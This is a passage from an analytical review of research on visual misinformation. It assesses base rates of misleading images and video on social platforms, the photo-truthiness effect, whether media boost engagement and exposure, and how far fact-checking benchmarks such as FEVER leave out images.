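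"Misleading" is also a weaker label here than in a fact check, because only one user had to consider a post misleading. In each category, raters agreed on a note for only about 28% to 36% of posts. For the rest, the label is based on the opinion of whoever wrote the notes.

With the help of a vision-language model, Chrysidis and colleagues sorted the pairs by type:

| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
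| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

A manual check of 600 pairs agreed with the labels 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the category. False context is therefore even more dominant for video than for images. The survey by Dufour and colleagues could not make this comparison. The miscaptioned group is broad, though, because the keyword rules treated the word "misleading" in a note as a sign of miscaptioning. It probably includes some of the slanted images that Borenstein and colleagues put in a separate category.

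### Video platforms in 2025

The best recent base rates for video come from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). This fact-checking organisation and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They searched six platforms for keywords on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant posts. They then drew 500 posts per platform in each country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000. The sample approximates what people saw, which neither the archives nor the Facebook study measured.

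Professional fact-checkers judged 25% of the TikTok posts to be misinformation, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.6% to 27.5%. The rate was 14.9% on Facebook, 12.3% on YouTube, 10.6% on X and 7.7% on Instagram. In spring 2025, Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) had found about 20% on TikTok and 8% on YouTube. Some of TikTok's increase could come from a change in data collection, since TikTok gave the researchers access to its API only after the first round.

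These figures depend on which posts are counted in the total. Science Feedback calculates misinformation as a share of three groups combined: misinformation, credible posts and unverifiable posts, such as opinions. It leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading narrative without a clear falsehood. With those included, the published percentages imply that about 19% of relevant TikTok posts were misinformation. Half the search terms were also ambiguous or typical of misinformation, which probably raises the rate. The figures don't measure the share of all TikTok videos that mislead, since most are not about these five topics.

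Differences in audience, topic and moderation could all matter more than video in explaining TikTok's higher misinformation rate. YouTube is also a video platform, but its rate is half of TikTok's and close to that of X, where people write much more. About half of TikTok's misinformation concerned health.

A different method gives a low figure for TikTok. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) compared transcripts of recommended videos with 20,950 headlines that Snopes and PolitiFact had rated false or unfounded. At a strict similarity threshold, fewer than 1% of videos matched in any political category. Transcripts contain only speech, so this method would miss an old clip with a false caption. It also can find only falsehoods that a fact-checker has already covered. The paper calls the analysis exploratory.

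Some studies of video and images are not designed to measure what share of posts is misleading. For *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns* (Anstead and Cammaerts, 2025), research assistants watched the feeds of dummy accounts during four elections in 2024 and saved 402 misleading items, but did not record the ordinary posts in between. The study's definition was also wide enough to include a fake video of the British politician Nigel Farage playing Minecraft, and 60% of the items were judged not credible.

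### Comparing the samples

| Study | Place and date | Unit counted | How an item came to count as false | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | US Facebook pages and groups, 2020 | Political image posts | Two expert coders | 23% |
| Garimella and Eckles | Indian public WhatsApp groups, 2018–19 | Shares of images | Journalists' quick judgement | About 13%, with 42% unclear |
| Reis and colleagues | Public WhatsApp groups, Brazil 2018 and India 2019 | Shares of images | Match with a debunked image | 6.5% and 0.4% |
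| Garimella and colleagues | Private WhatsApp groups in three countries, 2023–24 | Much-forwarded messages | Local annotators' checks | About 10% to 30% |
| Science Feedback | Four EU countries, October 2025 | Posts on five topics, weighted by views | Professional fact-checkers | TikTok 25%, YouTube 12% |

Measured rates of misinformation seem to depend at least as much on how researchers decide what is false as on the country or the year. The rates mostly fall between 10% and 30% when people judge each item, but they can drop below 1% on the same platform when software looks for a match with an existing fact check. The 23% for American political images and the 25% for European TikTok posts are close, but I wouldn't draw any conclusion from that, since one counts every post equally and the other is weighted towards posts with many views.

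### Why these percentages can't be compared with the 80%

The survey's 80% is the share of false claims that rely on media, while the 23% from Facebook is the share of political image posts that are false. Either figure could change without affecting the other.

To get from one to the other, one also needs to know how common image posts are and how often other posts mislead. Suppose that 40% of political posts are image posts, that 23% of those mislead, and that a proportion *r* of all other posts mislead. The share of misleading posts that have images is then

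0.4 × 0.23 / (0.4 × 0.23 + 0.6 × *r*).

If other posts mislead as often as image posts, so that *r* is 23%, image posts make up 40% of misleading posts. If *r* is 4%, they make up about 79%. The Facebook study would report 23% in both cases. The calculation is only an illustration, because it uses the 40% image share for all Facebook posts, and its "other posts" include videos, which the survey counts as media.

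The missing quantity is *r*, which requires the same coders to apply the same definition to posts with and without media. Science Feedback comes closest because its fact-checkers judged posts of every kind, but it reports its main results by platform and topic. It had requested random samples of posts from all six platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, but only LinkedIn, where it found the least misinformation, supplied one.

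## Experiments on whether a picture makes a claim more believable

The second premise, that a picture makes a claim seem more credible, rests on experiments that Newman and colleagues published in 2012. Other psychologists have since found the same effect many times, so it is probably real, but it is small and depends heavily on the setting. The 2012 experiments also didn't test online misinformation. Participants judged trivia and claims about celebrities, next to photographs that the researchers had chosen because they gave no evidence of whether the claims were true.

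Psychologists call such a photograph nonprobative, meaning it relates to the claim but gives no evidence for or against it. They call the added belief it produces the truthiness effect, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut rather than books.

### Celebrities, macadamia nuts and photographs that prove nothing

In the first of the four experiments, 92 psychology students in New Zealand saw 80 celebrity names and had three seconds to respond to each. Half the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and the other half "This famous person is dead". For every student, half the names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, such as a politician at a podium with microphones and a flag.

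The students were more inclined to answer "true" when a name came with a photo, whether the claim was that the person was alive or that the person was dead. This happened even though a picture of somebody giving a speech, for example, might reasonably suggest that the person is alive. The result was the same for 48 students in Canada who saw a new set of names. In both groups the photos had a clear effect only on unfamiliar names, although the difference in effect between familiar and unfamiliar names was statistically significant only in Canada.

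In the next experiment, half of 54 Canadian students saw photos beside some of the names. The other half saw short descriptions of the photos, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions raised belief about as much as the photos did.

This result complicates the argument about benchmarks. If a few related words have the same effect as a photograph, the study gives no reason to think that people find a claim with a picture more believable than a written claim with some extra detail. But the study had so few students that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference between words and photos.

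In the last experiment, 70 students in New Zealand judged general-knowledge claims, some of which appeared with a photo. For example, students judged whether macadamias and peaches belong to one evolutionary family, in some cases with a picture of the nuts beside the claim. Photos again raised belief, but the effect was clear only for difficult claims.

The researchers reported effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers due to the photos after setting aside variation due to other factors. It was 0.05 and 0.19 in the two celebrity experiments, 0.17 in the comparison with words, and 0.09 for general knowledge. These values make the effect look larger than it would in everyday terms, because each student judged items both with and without extra information and the calculation removes stable differences between students.

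The photographs in these experiments are also mostly decorative, such as a bowl of macadamia nuts beside a claim about the nut's ancestry. Dufour and colleagues left decorative images out of their count. In the Lahore post, by contrast, the photograph was the supposed evidence. The 80% figure and the truthiness effect therefore mostly concern different kinds of pictures. A picture that looks like proof probably increases belief in a claim at least as much as a decorative one does, but that needs its own experiments.

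### More belief, but no better judgement

If people answer "true" more often, they may have become better at recognising true claims, or they may have become readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study memory and perception, separates these possibilities. Let *H* be the rate at which people answer "true" to true claims, and *F* the rate at which they answer "true" to false claims. Then

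*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0. The value *d′* measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, and is 0 if they cannot tell them apart. The value *c* measures bias, and is 0 if people lean neither way and negative if they lean towards "true".

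As an invented example, suppose people who see no photos accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The *z* values are about 0.25 and −0.25, so *d′* is about 0.51 and *c* is 0. If photos raise both rates by six points, to 66% and 46%, the *z* values become about 0.41 and −0.10. *d′* stays near 0.51 but *c* moves to about −0.16, which means that people believe more of what they read but are no better at telling true claims from false ones.

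The example is close to laboratory results. In three experiments with 628 Americans, *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) found that related photos shifted *c* towards "true" by an average of 0.16 but had no consistent effect on *d′*.

Such a shift does more harm when more of the claims are false. With the invented numbers, if half the claims are false, people are right 60% of the time with or without photos. If nine in ten are false, photos lower accuracy from 60% to about 55%. If only a quarter are false, roughly the share that Science Feedback measured on TikTok, photos raise it to 63%, even though people also believe more of the false claims.

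### Why a useless photograph might help

Psychologists have two main explanations. The first is fluency. A photo of a thermometer makes a claim about thermometers easier to picture and understand, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true. The second is imagined evidence. People search the photo for support and find something that seems to confirm the claim. One participant in a pilot study accepted the claim about macadamia nuts because, in the photo, "they kind of look like peaches".

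For most claims, both explanations predict the same result. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, used comparisons for which the predictions differ, such as the claim that shrimp will have increased more in price than roses in three months. Earlier research suggests that people who read this sentence think about shrimp first and then compare shrimp with roses. A photo of shrimp should make that easier, while a photo of roses should make it harder. If people treat photos as evidence, either photo should make the claim more believable, because both relate to it.

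In two online experiments with 1,200 participants in total, each person judged twelve such claims. In the first experiment, people answered "true" 53.1% of the time without a photo, 57.7% with a photo of the item named first, and 47.7% with a photo of the item named second. The second experiment left out the labels identifying the items in the photos. The pattern was the same but weaker, and the overall drop for the item named second was no longer statistically significant.

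Zhang and colleagues also gave some participants familiar goods and others obscure ones, such as betel. The changes in "true" answers, in percentage points compared with no photo, were as follows:

| | Obscure goods, first and second experiment | Familiar goods, first and second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the item named first | +8.9 and +7.0 | +0.3 and +1.5 |
| Photo of the item named second | −2.9 and +1.0 | −7.9 and −5.3 |

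This fits the fluency account well. Everyone can already picture shrimp, so a photo adds little, but a photo of betel helps many people picture it. A photo of the second item disrupts the comparison most when the first item would otherwise be easy to imagine.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that the effect isn't simply due to photos making an item seem important, and so more likely to rise in price, because that would not explain why familiarity matters. But their experiments don't show that people never treat photographs as evidence, since few would expect a picture of a shrimp to help predict future prices. People might still treat a photograph as evidence when it supposedly shows the event in the claim.

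### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

*The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) provides the best recent estimates of the effect's size. Its review of selected earlier studies puts the typical effect at about *d* = 0.20 (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), which is small by the usual conventions. King-Nyberg notes that this figure may be inflated because journals prefer to publish positive results.

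His thesis reports six experiments with about 1,750 participants in total. The researchers registered each experiment in advance, so they could not adjust the hypothesis to the results. In the standard procedure, where people judge a claim as soon as they see it, the average effect was *d* = 0.21. In two of the experiments, people accepted 66% and 67% of claims with photos, compared with 63% of those without.

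The fifth experiment found no significant effect, even in the standard procedure. King-Nyberg thinks this was probably bad luck, since with 138 people in that group the chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size was below 70%. That is plausible, but he left the experiment out of the average, which makes the effect look slightly larger.

Repetition had a much greater effect than photographs. Some participants first saw the claims, with or without photos, and judged them several minutes later without photos. In the fourth experiment, these participants accepted 73% of the claims, compared with 56% among those who judged each claim the first time they saw it. This 17-point difference is much larger than the three points added by a photo.

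The effect of adding a photo also varied widely between claims. Some claims were consistently more believable than others across experiments, but the effect of adding a photo was much less consistent, and a few photos repeatedly lowered belief. The average effect therefore may not apply to a particular post.

*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (Fenn and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the effect lasts longer than several minutes. People judged a series of trivia claims, half of them shown with photos, then judged the same claims again two days later without any photos. They were still more likely to judge a claim true if it had originally come with a photo, and the effect was about as large as before.

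In this design, people may have remembered their first answers and repeated them. King-Nyberg's delayed procedure avoids this problem because participants did not judge whether a claim was true when they first saw it with its photo. The effect still appeared, with an average *d* of 0.29, but it disappeared when participants first saw the photos alone and saw the claims only later. A photo seems to have a lasting effect only when people see it together with the claim. However, these tests covered a delay of only minutes, so the two-day result still depends on the weaker design.

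### What happens when every claim has a picture

In almost all of these experiments, each person saw some claims with photos and some without. In 2015, Newman and colleagues tested whether that contrast matters and found that it does, which is a serious problem for applying the effect to social media.

They ran eight experiments and varied which kinds of photo each person saw. In the first four, everybody saw some claims with related photos, some with unrelated photos and some with none. Related photos raised belief, but unrelated ones, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers, made no difference. In the next two, each person saw only one kind of photo, mixed with claims that had none. Related photos again raised belief, but unrelated photos now lowered it. The average shifts in *c* were 0.17 towards "true" for related photos and 0.10 towards "false" for unrelated ones.

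In the last two experiments, with 602 people in total, each person saw only related photos, only unrelated photos or no photos. Neither effect appeared. Related photos shifted ratings by an average of 0.02 towards "false", with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 towards "false" to 0.07 towards "true". King-Nyberg suggests that this design may have lacked the power to detect an effect, but the interval excludes a shift of 0.16, so any effect of related photos was much smaller than in the mixed designs.

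Newman and colleagues' explanation is that a claim feels unusually easy to process only if other claims feel harder, so none stands out when every claim has a related photo. They also suggest that people may use whatever clue varies between claims. If every claim has a photo, or none does, people may turn to another clue, such as how familiar the subject is.

Participants in these experiments weren't scrolling through a feed, so what follows is inference. On a platform where nearly every post has a picture or video, such as TikTok or Instagram, a decorative picture may give a claim little or no advantage. The effect is more likely in a mixed setting like the Indian WhatsApp groups that Garimella and Eckles studied, where written messages and images were both common. The premises of the argument are therefore in some tension, because the more common pictures become, the less a picture should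 stand out. A picture might still help if people compare the post with things they read elsewhere, but no experiment here tests that.

### News headlines with and without photographs

News headlines are closer to what people see online. In *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines* (Smelter and Calvillo, 2020), 659 participants across four experiments rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. They rated headlines with pictures as more accurate, and the increase was similar for true and false ones. As in the invented example, belief rose overall, but people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones changed little.

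Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found no effect of pictures on believability in three experiments. In the first, 87 students in Oslo rated the truth of statements about topics such as health and politics on a six-point scale. The average rating was 4.06 with a picture and 4.04 without. In the second, with 91 students, the average was 4.21 with a picture and 4.18 without. The third used news headlines laid out like Facebook posts, which 64 participants in Germany rated 3.63 on average with a picture and 3.58 without.

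The source of a statement mattered far more. In the first experiment, statements from an expert source, such as a university, averaged 4.36, while those from a layperson with an unrelated job averaged 3.73. Repetition also raised belief in the two experiments that tested it.

These results don't rule out a small effect of pictures. The researchers chose their sample sizes to detect moderate effects, and Nadarevic and colleagues cite an average truthiness effect of only *d* = 0.23. All three differences were in the expected direction. But any such effect is tiny compared with the influence of who made the claim. Posts on a real platform show a source, and many people see the same claim repeatedly, so these experiments are probably a better guide to social media than experiments that use trivia without a source.

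Nadarevic and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Cardwell and colleagues in which photos increased belief in positive claims but not in negative ones. Many false posts make accusations or warn of a danger, and a decorative photo may not make those any more believable. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues studied a different kind of falsehood, misleading details that people receive after an event and that distort their memory of it. The details did distort memory, but adding photographs did not make people answer "true" more often.

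### Pictures and video offered as proof

A few experiments have paired false political stories with images that seem to support them. For *A picture paints a thousand lies* (2020), Hameleers, Powell and colleagues showed a diverse sample of 1,404 US citizens disinformation about school shootings and refugees, either as text alone or with an image. Participants found the version with an image "slightly more credible", whether the post seemed to come from an established news source or an ordinary citizen. In a summary of the study, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this discouraging evidence about people's media literacy.

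This experiment would be a better citation for the second premise than the 2012 study because it tested false political claims instead of trivia. However, it found only that images made the claims "slightly more credible" on two topics, which doesn't establish that images make misinformation convincing in general.

Video might make a claim more believable than a still picture does, because people tend to trust media that look and sound like direct experience. *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an article on visual disinformation, calls this mental shortcut the realism heuristic. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared political videos with written versions of the same messages. People found the videos more believable, but the videos were only slightly better at changing their minds. People can believe that a politician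 said something without agreeing with it, so a study that measures only credibility can't show whether a false video changes anyone's opinions.

Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, tested text, AI-generated still images and real video taken out of context in one preregistered experiment. Their 982 American participants read mock news articles falsely claiming that a missile had hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014, and that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had agreed a peace deal. Each participant saw only one format.

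The format made no difference to credibility for the missing aircraft, but people found the video about the peace deal more credible than the text and were more willing to engage with it. AI-generated images rarely did better than text on either topic. Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that video helps when the issue is prominent and divisive and when plausible real footage exists. That seems sensible, since viewers have seen many clips of the two presidents but none of a missile hitting MH370. The explanation fits both topics, but it is still a guess because only two were tested.

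The truthiness effect seems to need a contrast between formats, but the Ukraine video raised belief without one. A clip that looks like proof may therefore work differently from a decorative photo, perhaps because viewers treat it as evidence. The Ukraine video paired real footage with a false description, which is also the most common type of misleading video in the Community Notes data.

The weak result for AI images is limited evidence about today's image generators, which have improved a great deal since the researchers collected their data in December 2023. Participants also saw still images beside an article, which differs from watching a realistic AI-generated video.

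In an experiment described in the news article *Repeated fake images trick your brain into thinking they're real*, people looked at authentic photographs and AI-generated images, then judged whether each image in a second set showed something real. They rated images they had seen before as more credible, including the AI-generated ones. The increase was larger among people who were generally more sceptical. This is the repetition effect applied to pictures, and it could matter when an image goes viral. However, the participants judged whether the images were real, not whether claims attached to them were true.

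Corrections seem to work whatever format the misinformation takes. In the 2020 experiment, fact checks helped counter the disinformation, and could do so even when it matched people's political views. Hameleers and van der Meer found that fact checks reduced the credibility of text, AI images and video by roughly the same amount. A fact-checking system may therefore not need a different kind of correction for each medium, but it still has to work out what is false about a picture before correcting it.

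## Studies of whether images bring a post more attention

The third premise is that images and video increase a claim's exposure. Cao and colleagues cite Li and Xie's 2020 marketing study for this, but Li and Xie counted likes and retweets rather than views, and they studied posts about airlines and SUVs. Later research on misleading posts supports the premise fairly well for video and poorly for still images.

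### Exposure, engagement and belief

Platforms report exposure as views or impressions. Neither exposure nor engagement shows whether people believe a claim, since they can repost it to mock it or believe it without interacting with the post.

Engagement can bring a post to more people in two ways. A repost shows the post to the reposter's followers. Platforms also rank feeds partly by reposts, likes and replies, as Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) explain in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. If early viewers respond to a post, the platform shows it to more people, some of whom also respond.

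How much an image increases a post's audience depends on how much of that audience comes through reposts. If each viewer brings in an average of *q* new viewers by reposting, and *q* is below 1, the total audience is 1/(1 − *q*) times the initial audience. An image that makes people 30% more likely to repost would raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.65, and the total audience would grow by 43%. If *q* started at 0.1, the same image would raise it to 0.13, and the total audience would grow by only 3%.

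Engagement with a post can also fall much more than exposure to it. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X for which users had proposed a Community Note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than expected, but views were only 13.5% lower. These percentages measure the effect of notes and don't carry over to images, but they show that reposts can be a poor guide to audience size.

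### Retweets of posts about airlines and SUVs

In *Using Images to Increase Social Media Engagement*, Li and Xie (2021) summarise their 2020 study for an audience of estate agents. They collected two sets of posts from Twitter and one from Instagram. The sets held more than 34,000 tweets and about 2,000 Instagram posts, according to a German column by the marketing professor Marko Sarstedt, hosted by the marketing association BVMC.

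Including an image raised retweets by an average of 119% and likes by 87% for tweets about air travel. For tweets about SUVs, the increases were 213% and 151%. These estimates come only from Twitter, where posts with and without pictures appear side by side. Tweets that linked to a picture instead of displaying it did worse than tweets with text alone, so an image seems to help only if people can see it in the feed.

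Engagement also depended on the type of picture, with professional photographs drawing the most and screenshots the least. This complicates the idea that images bring misinformation more attention, because screenshots are a common form of misinformation. Pictures with human faces increased engagement on Twitter but not on Instagram. Li and Xie suggest that faces are too common on Instagram to stand out, much as a photo stops making a claim more believable when every claim has one.

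People who tweet pictures may have more followers, or may save their pictures for news that would do well anyway. Li and Xie describe the analysis they used to establish cause and effect only as "pretty complex", and Sarstedt mentions deep-learning models and a complex experimental design. But the study used real tweets, whose writers decided which ones got pictures, so any correction depends on assumptions about those decisions. The committee that gave the study a prize wrote more cautiously of an "association between pictures and engagement", according to the American Marketing Association's *Yiyi Li and Ying Xie Win 2025 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award* (2025).

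Li and Xie's study is reasonable evidence that tweets with pictures get more engagement, but it did not measure exposure. It was also not about misinformation. They chose posts by brand and product, and do not report analysing whether the posts were true.

Other researchers also treat retweets as a measure of audience. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes an analysis of more than 20,000 tweets by HIV experts that looked for features, including visuals, that could bring messages "a larger audience through retweets". More retweets probably mean more viewers, but a retweet count does not show how many more.

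### How "more engagement" became "spreads faster"

In the abstract of their 2023 survey, Akhtar and colleagues state that multimodal misinformation "spreads faster than its text-only counterparts". In the introduction, they claim that multimodal content in general spreads faster and gets more engagement than text-only posts, citing only Li and Xie.

Li and Xie's study supports the part of the claim about engagement but not the part about speed. To compare speeds, researchers need to know when each retweet happened. A tweet that collects 200 retweets over a month has spread further than one that collects 100 in an hour, but not faster. The abstract also applies the claim to misinformation, which Li and Xie did not study.

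Matatov, Naaman and Amir (2022), in *Stop the [Image] Steal*, followed the forty most popular images from the campaign that falsely called the 2020 US election stolen. Most of the images reached a significant portion of their total spread on Twitter within several hours. The analysis covered only images, and popular written tweets may spread just as fast.

In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) conclude that misinformation with AI-generated images spreads "faster and further" than other misinformation. They grouped 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities into about 1,800 cascades, which are sets of posts that share the same image or repost one another. Cascades with both misinformation and AI-generated images reached their peak rate of resharing soonest, after an average of 174 hours. Cascades with misinformation alone took an average of 2,370 hours, or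 about 99 days, to get their first repost.

This comparison has no text-only group either, and its misinformation labels are rough, since they came from a classifier that agreed with human reviewers on about 79.5% of 100 titles. The figures for cascade shape are also less informative than they look. The average depth, meaning the longest chain of reposts, is exactly one less than the average size in each of the three groups that contain misinformation, AI images or both. We would expect this if nearly every cascade were a single chain, which the method tends to produce because it attaches any repost without a recorded parent to the post just before it.

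### Misleading photographs on Twitter and Reddit

In *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media*, Wang, Tahmasbi and colleagues studied misleading images directly. "Fauxtography" means news pictures that give a questionable or false sense of the events they seem to show, through editing or a false caption.

The researchers took public posts from July 2016 to October 2018 and compared a digital fingerprint of each image with those of 5,789 images from the photography section of Snopes. Two images counted as a match if their fingerprints differed in no more than six places. In a manual check, 89% of the matches at this threshold were correct, and the threshold caught 69% of the true matches. The researchers left out images with one dominant background colour, including many screenshots, because the fingerprints don't work well on them.

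For comparison, they collected other posts by the same users. The figures below are the percentages of posts that passed each mark.

| | More than 10 retweets | More than 10 likes | More than 10 Reddit comments | Reddit score above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with a claim that Snopes rated false | 42% | 46% | 23% | 53% |
| Image with a claim that Snopes rated true | 43% | 47% | 23% | 53% |
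| Any other image | 34% | 38% | 4.8% | 20% |
| No image | 26% | 29% | 4.6% | 15% |

Posts with ordinary images got somewhat more attention than posts without images on Twitter, but ordinary images made almost no difference to the number of comments on Reddit. Posts with images that Snopes had checked got even more attention on both platforms, whether Snopes had found the claim true or false. Wang and colleagues suggest that such images attract people because they are controversial and sensational, whether or not they are accurate.

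A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that Snopes selected images that were already popular. As the researchers note, these images had to spread widely before anybody thought them worth a fact check. This affects true and false images alike, so it does less to weaken the finding that truth made little difference.

That finding has a different weakness. The method matches only the picture, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a tweet repeated the false caption, gave the correct one or debunked it. The method would count the Lahore photograph as a false image even if the tweet described the fire accurately.

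Comparing tweets from the same users also doesn't fully control for differences between accounts. The researchers pooled all the posts, so people who tweet constantly posted a large share of the ordinary tweets but may have posted only one checked image. For retweets, the researchers counted engagement with the original tweet, which came from a different account.

The accounts involved can greatly affect how often tweets are retweeted. In a separate analysis of tweets that linked to news articles, 82% of the ordinary tweets used for comparison had more than ten retweets, compared with 26% of the tweets without images in the main analysis. This 56-point gap is probably mainly because the two analyses involved different users, and it is several times as large as any difference between tweets with and without images.

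### Misleading posts on X, with and without media

The closest test of the third premise comes from Drolsbach and colleagues, although their main subject was AI-generated misinformation. They analysed 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a Community Note rated helpful, many of which had no media. Their data included impressions, reposts and likes. They used regression to estimate the difference each feature makes with the others held constant, including topic, sentiment, month, and the size and age of the account.

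The percentages below follow from the coefficients in a version of their model that also controls for whether a note-writer reported manipulated media. Their main model gives nearly the same results for reposts.

| | Reposts | Likes | Impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, compared with no media | +31% | +43% | −7% |
| Video, compared with no media | +46% | +23% | +27% |
| Verified account, compared with unverified | −41% | −33% | +89% |

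In the best available data, misleading posts with images got more reposts and likes than those without media, but slightly fewer people saw them. Videos did better on all three measures. This is another reason to doubt the case for building benchmarks around still images, along with video being more common in recent fact checks.

The figures for verified accounts show that engagement and exposure can differ widely. Drolsbach and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system may show posts by verified users to more people, who then don't respond to them any more than usual. X might also rank some formats above others. If it did, video's greater exposure would be partly due to a ranking rule, which X could change at any time.

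The small negative result for images could easily be wrong. Every post in the data had a helpful note, and a post needs attention from many users to get one. If false text needs a larger audience than a false picture before users agree on a note, the text-only posts in the data would have unusually large audiences. This would hide any extra exposure that images bring.

The control for account size may also be weak. Drolsbach and colleagues describe standardizing follower counts but don't mention taking logarithms. The standard deviation is about seven million followers, so an account with 500,000 followers is treated as hardly different from one with 1,000. The model would predict only about 1.5% more reposts for the larger account, which is implausibly little. If users with large and small followings differ in how often they post pictures, the estimates for images would include some of the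 effect of account size.

### AI-generated images and video

In the same data, AI-generated misinformation received 12% more impressions, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than other misleading posts after the researchers controlled for the type of post and account. Without those controls, the difference in impressions was 40%.

The AI-generated posts drew more attention but were also less believable, according to a language model. It rated 77% of them low in believability, compared with 62% of the other misleading posts, though its input indicated that the posts were misleading. The researchers identified AI content from what the notes said about it, so any AI image good enough to fool the note-writers would count as ordinary misinformation, and the posts counted as AI-generated would tend to be the obvious fakes.

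Chrysidis and colleagues studied which types of misleading media go viral. They added up the retweets, likes and replies for each post, and called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for its medium that month. They then divided each type's share of the viral posts by its share of all posts, so a value above 1 means that the type is overrepresented among viral posts. The average was 1.56 for AI-generated images and 1.25 for AI-generated video, compared with 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned video.

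Miscaptioned posts therefore do slightly worse than average in the top 1%, despite being the most common type. The averages are unstable because that group contains only about twenty or thirty entries a month. The researchers also left views out of their measure of virality, so it is another measure of engagement. Miscaptioned posts drew more replies and reposts relative to their likes, which the researchers take as a sign of discussion or controversy.

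Much of the spread of AI images may come from a small number of accounts. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied posts about the 2024 US presidential election and judged about 12% of the images to be AI-generated. Roughly 10% of the people who spread such images were responsible for 80% of them. The heaviest spreaders were more likely to pay for X Premium and to show signs of automation, and either could affect a post's reach regardless of what its images look like.

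### What a better test would look like

In all of these estimates, people chose which posts to illustrate, so the illustrated posts may also differ from the others in topic, timing and account. Random assignment would remove this problem. An organisation that posts often could write each message in advance, then toss a coin to decide whether to add a picture. The two groups of posts would match on average in those other respects, and the organisation could compare how many impressions each group received.

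Such an experiment would need a lot of posts, because a few posts get most of the views. For a simple comparison of averages, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*m*)² / *d*²

where *m* is the average number of impressions, *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the proportional difference to detect. The two constants correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. In the data from Drolsbach and colleagues, *s* is about 3.2 times *m*. If an organisation's posts varied as much, it would need about 16,000 posts in each group to detect a 10% difference, or about 1,800 to detect a 30% difference. Posts from a single account probably vary less, which would bring the numbers down.

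A platform could instead show the same post with its picture to some users and without it to others. This would measure very precisely how each viewer responds, but not how far the post would spread, because users in the two groups affect each other, as Slaughter and colleagues note about tests of Community Notes. If people who see the picture repost more, their followers in the other group also see the post more often, which shrinks the difference in exposure between the groups.

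Neither design is ethical for harmful falsehoods, since it would mean deliberately spreading them. Researchers could use accurate posts and assume that pictures affect false ones similarly, which Wang and colleagues' results make plausible. They could also show false posts to volunteers in a simulated feed and correct them afterwards. That would be safer, but it would measure only what people choose to share, and researchers would have to model the audience those shares would reach.

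## What text-only benchmarks contain and what they discard

Many fact-checking benchmarks include images or video, so the fourth premise, that they are almost wholly textual, is wrong by count. AVerImaTeC, by Cao and colleagues, lists eight earlier datasets that focus mainly on written claims and fifteen with image-text claims. Rothermel and colleagues list 23 earlier benchmarks with images or video.

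The premise is much more accurate for benchmarks that test the whole fact-checking process. Ten of the fifteen image-text datasets consist partly or wholly of invented claims, and according to Cao and colleagues none of the fifteen has annotated evidence. Only one earlier dataset in their comparison has real claims that make sense on their own and enough evidence from the open web that was published before the claim. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos presented that dataset in *AVERITEC* (2023) and deliberately left out claims about images.

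### Claims written from Wikipedia

FEVER (2018) contains 185,445 claims, and its successor FEVEROUS (2021) contains 87,026. Annotators wrote the claims specifically for these benchmarks, using Wikipedia, and made false ones by altering existing sentences. For example, an annotator might change the year in a sentence about when a bridge opened. A system then has to find the passage that supports or refutes the claim. In FEVEROUS, the evidence can also be a table.

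The claims in these datasets never appeared in a post, so there were no pictures to remove. Schlichtkrull and colleagues object that such claims differ from the ones journalists check, and the missing pictures are only part of that difference. Adding a photograph of the bridge would not make the claim any more like the Lahore post.

### Real claims stored as text

LIAR (2017) and MultiFC (2019), which has 36,534 claims, take their claims from fact-checkers. Some of these claims may well have come with a picture, but the datasets store only text.

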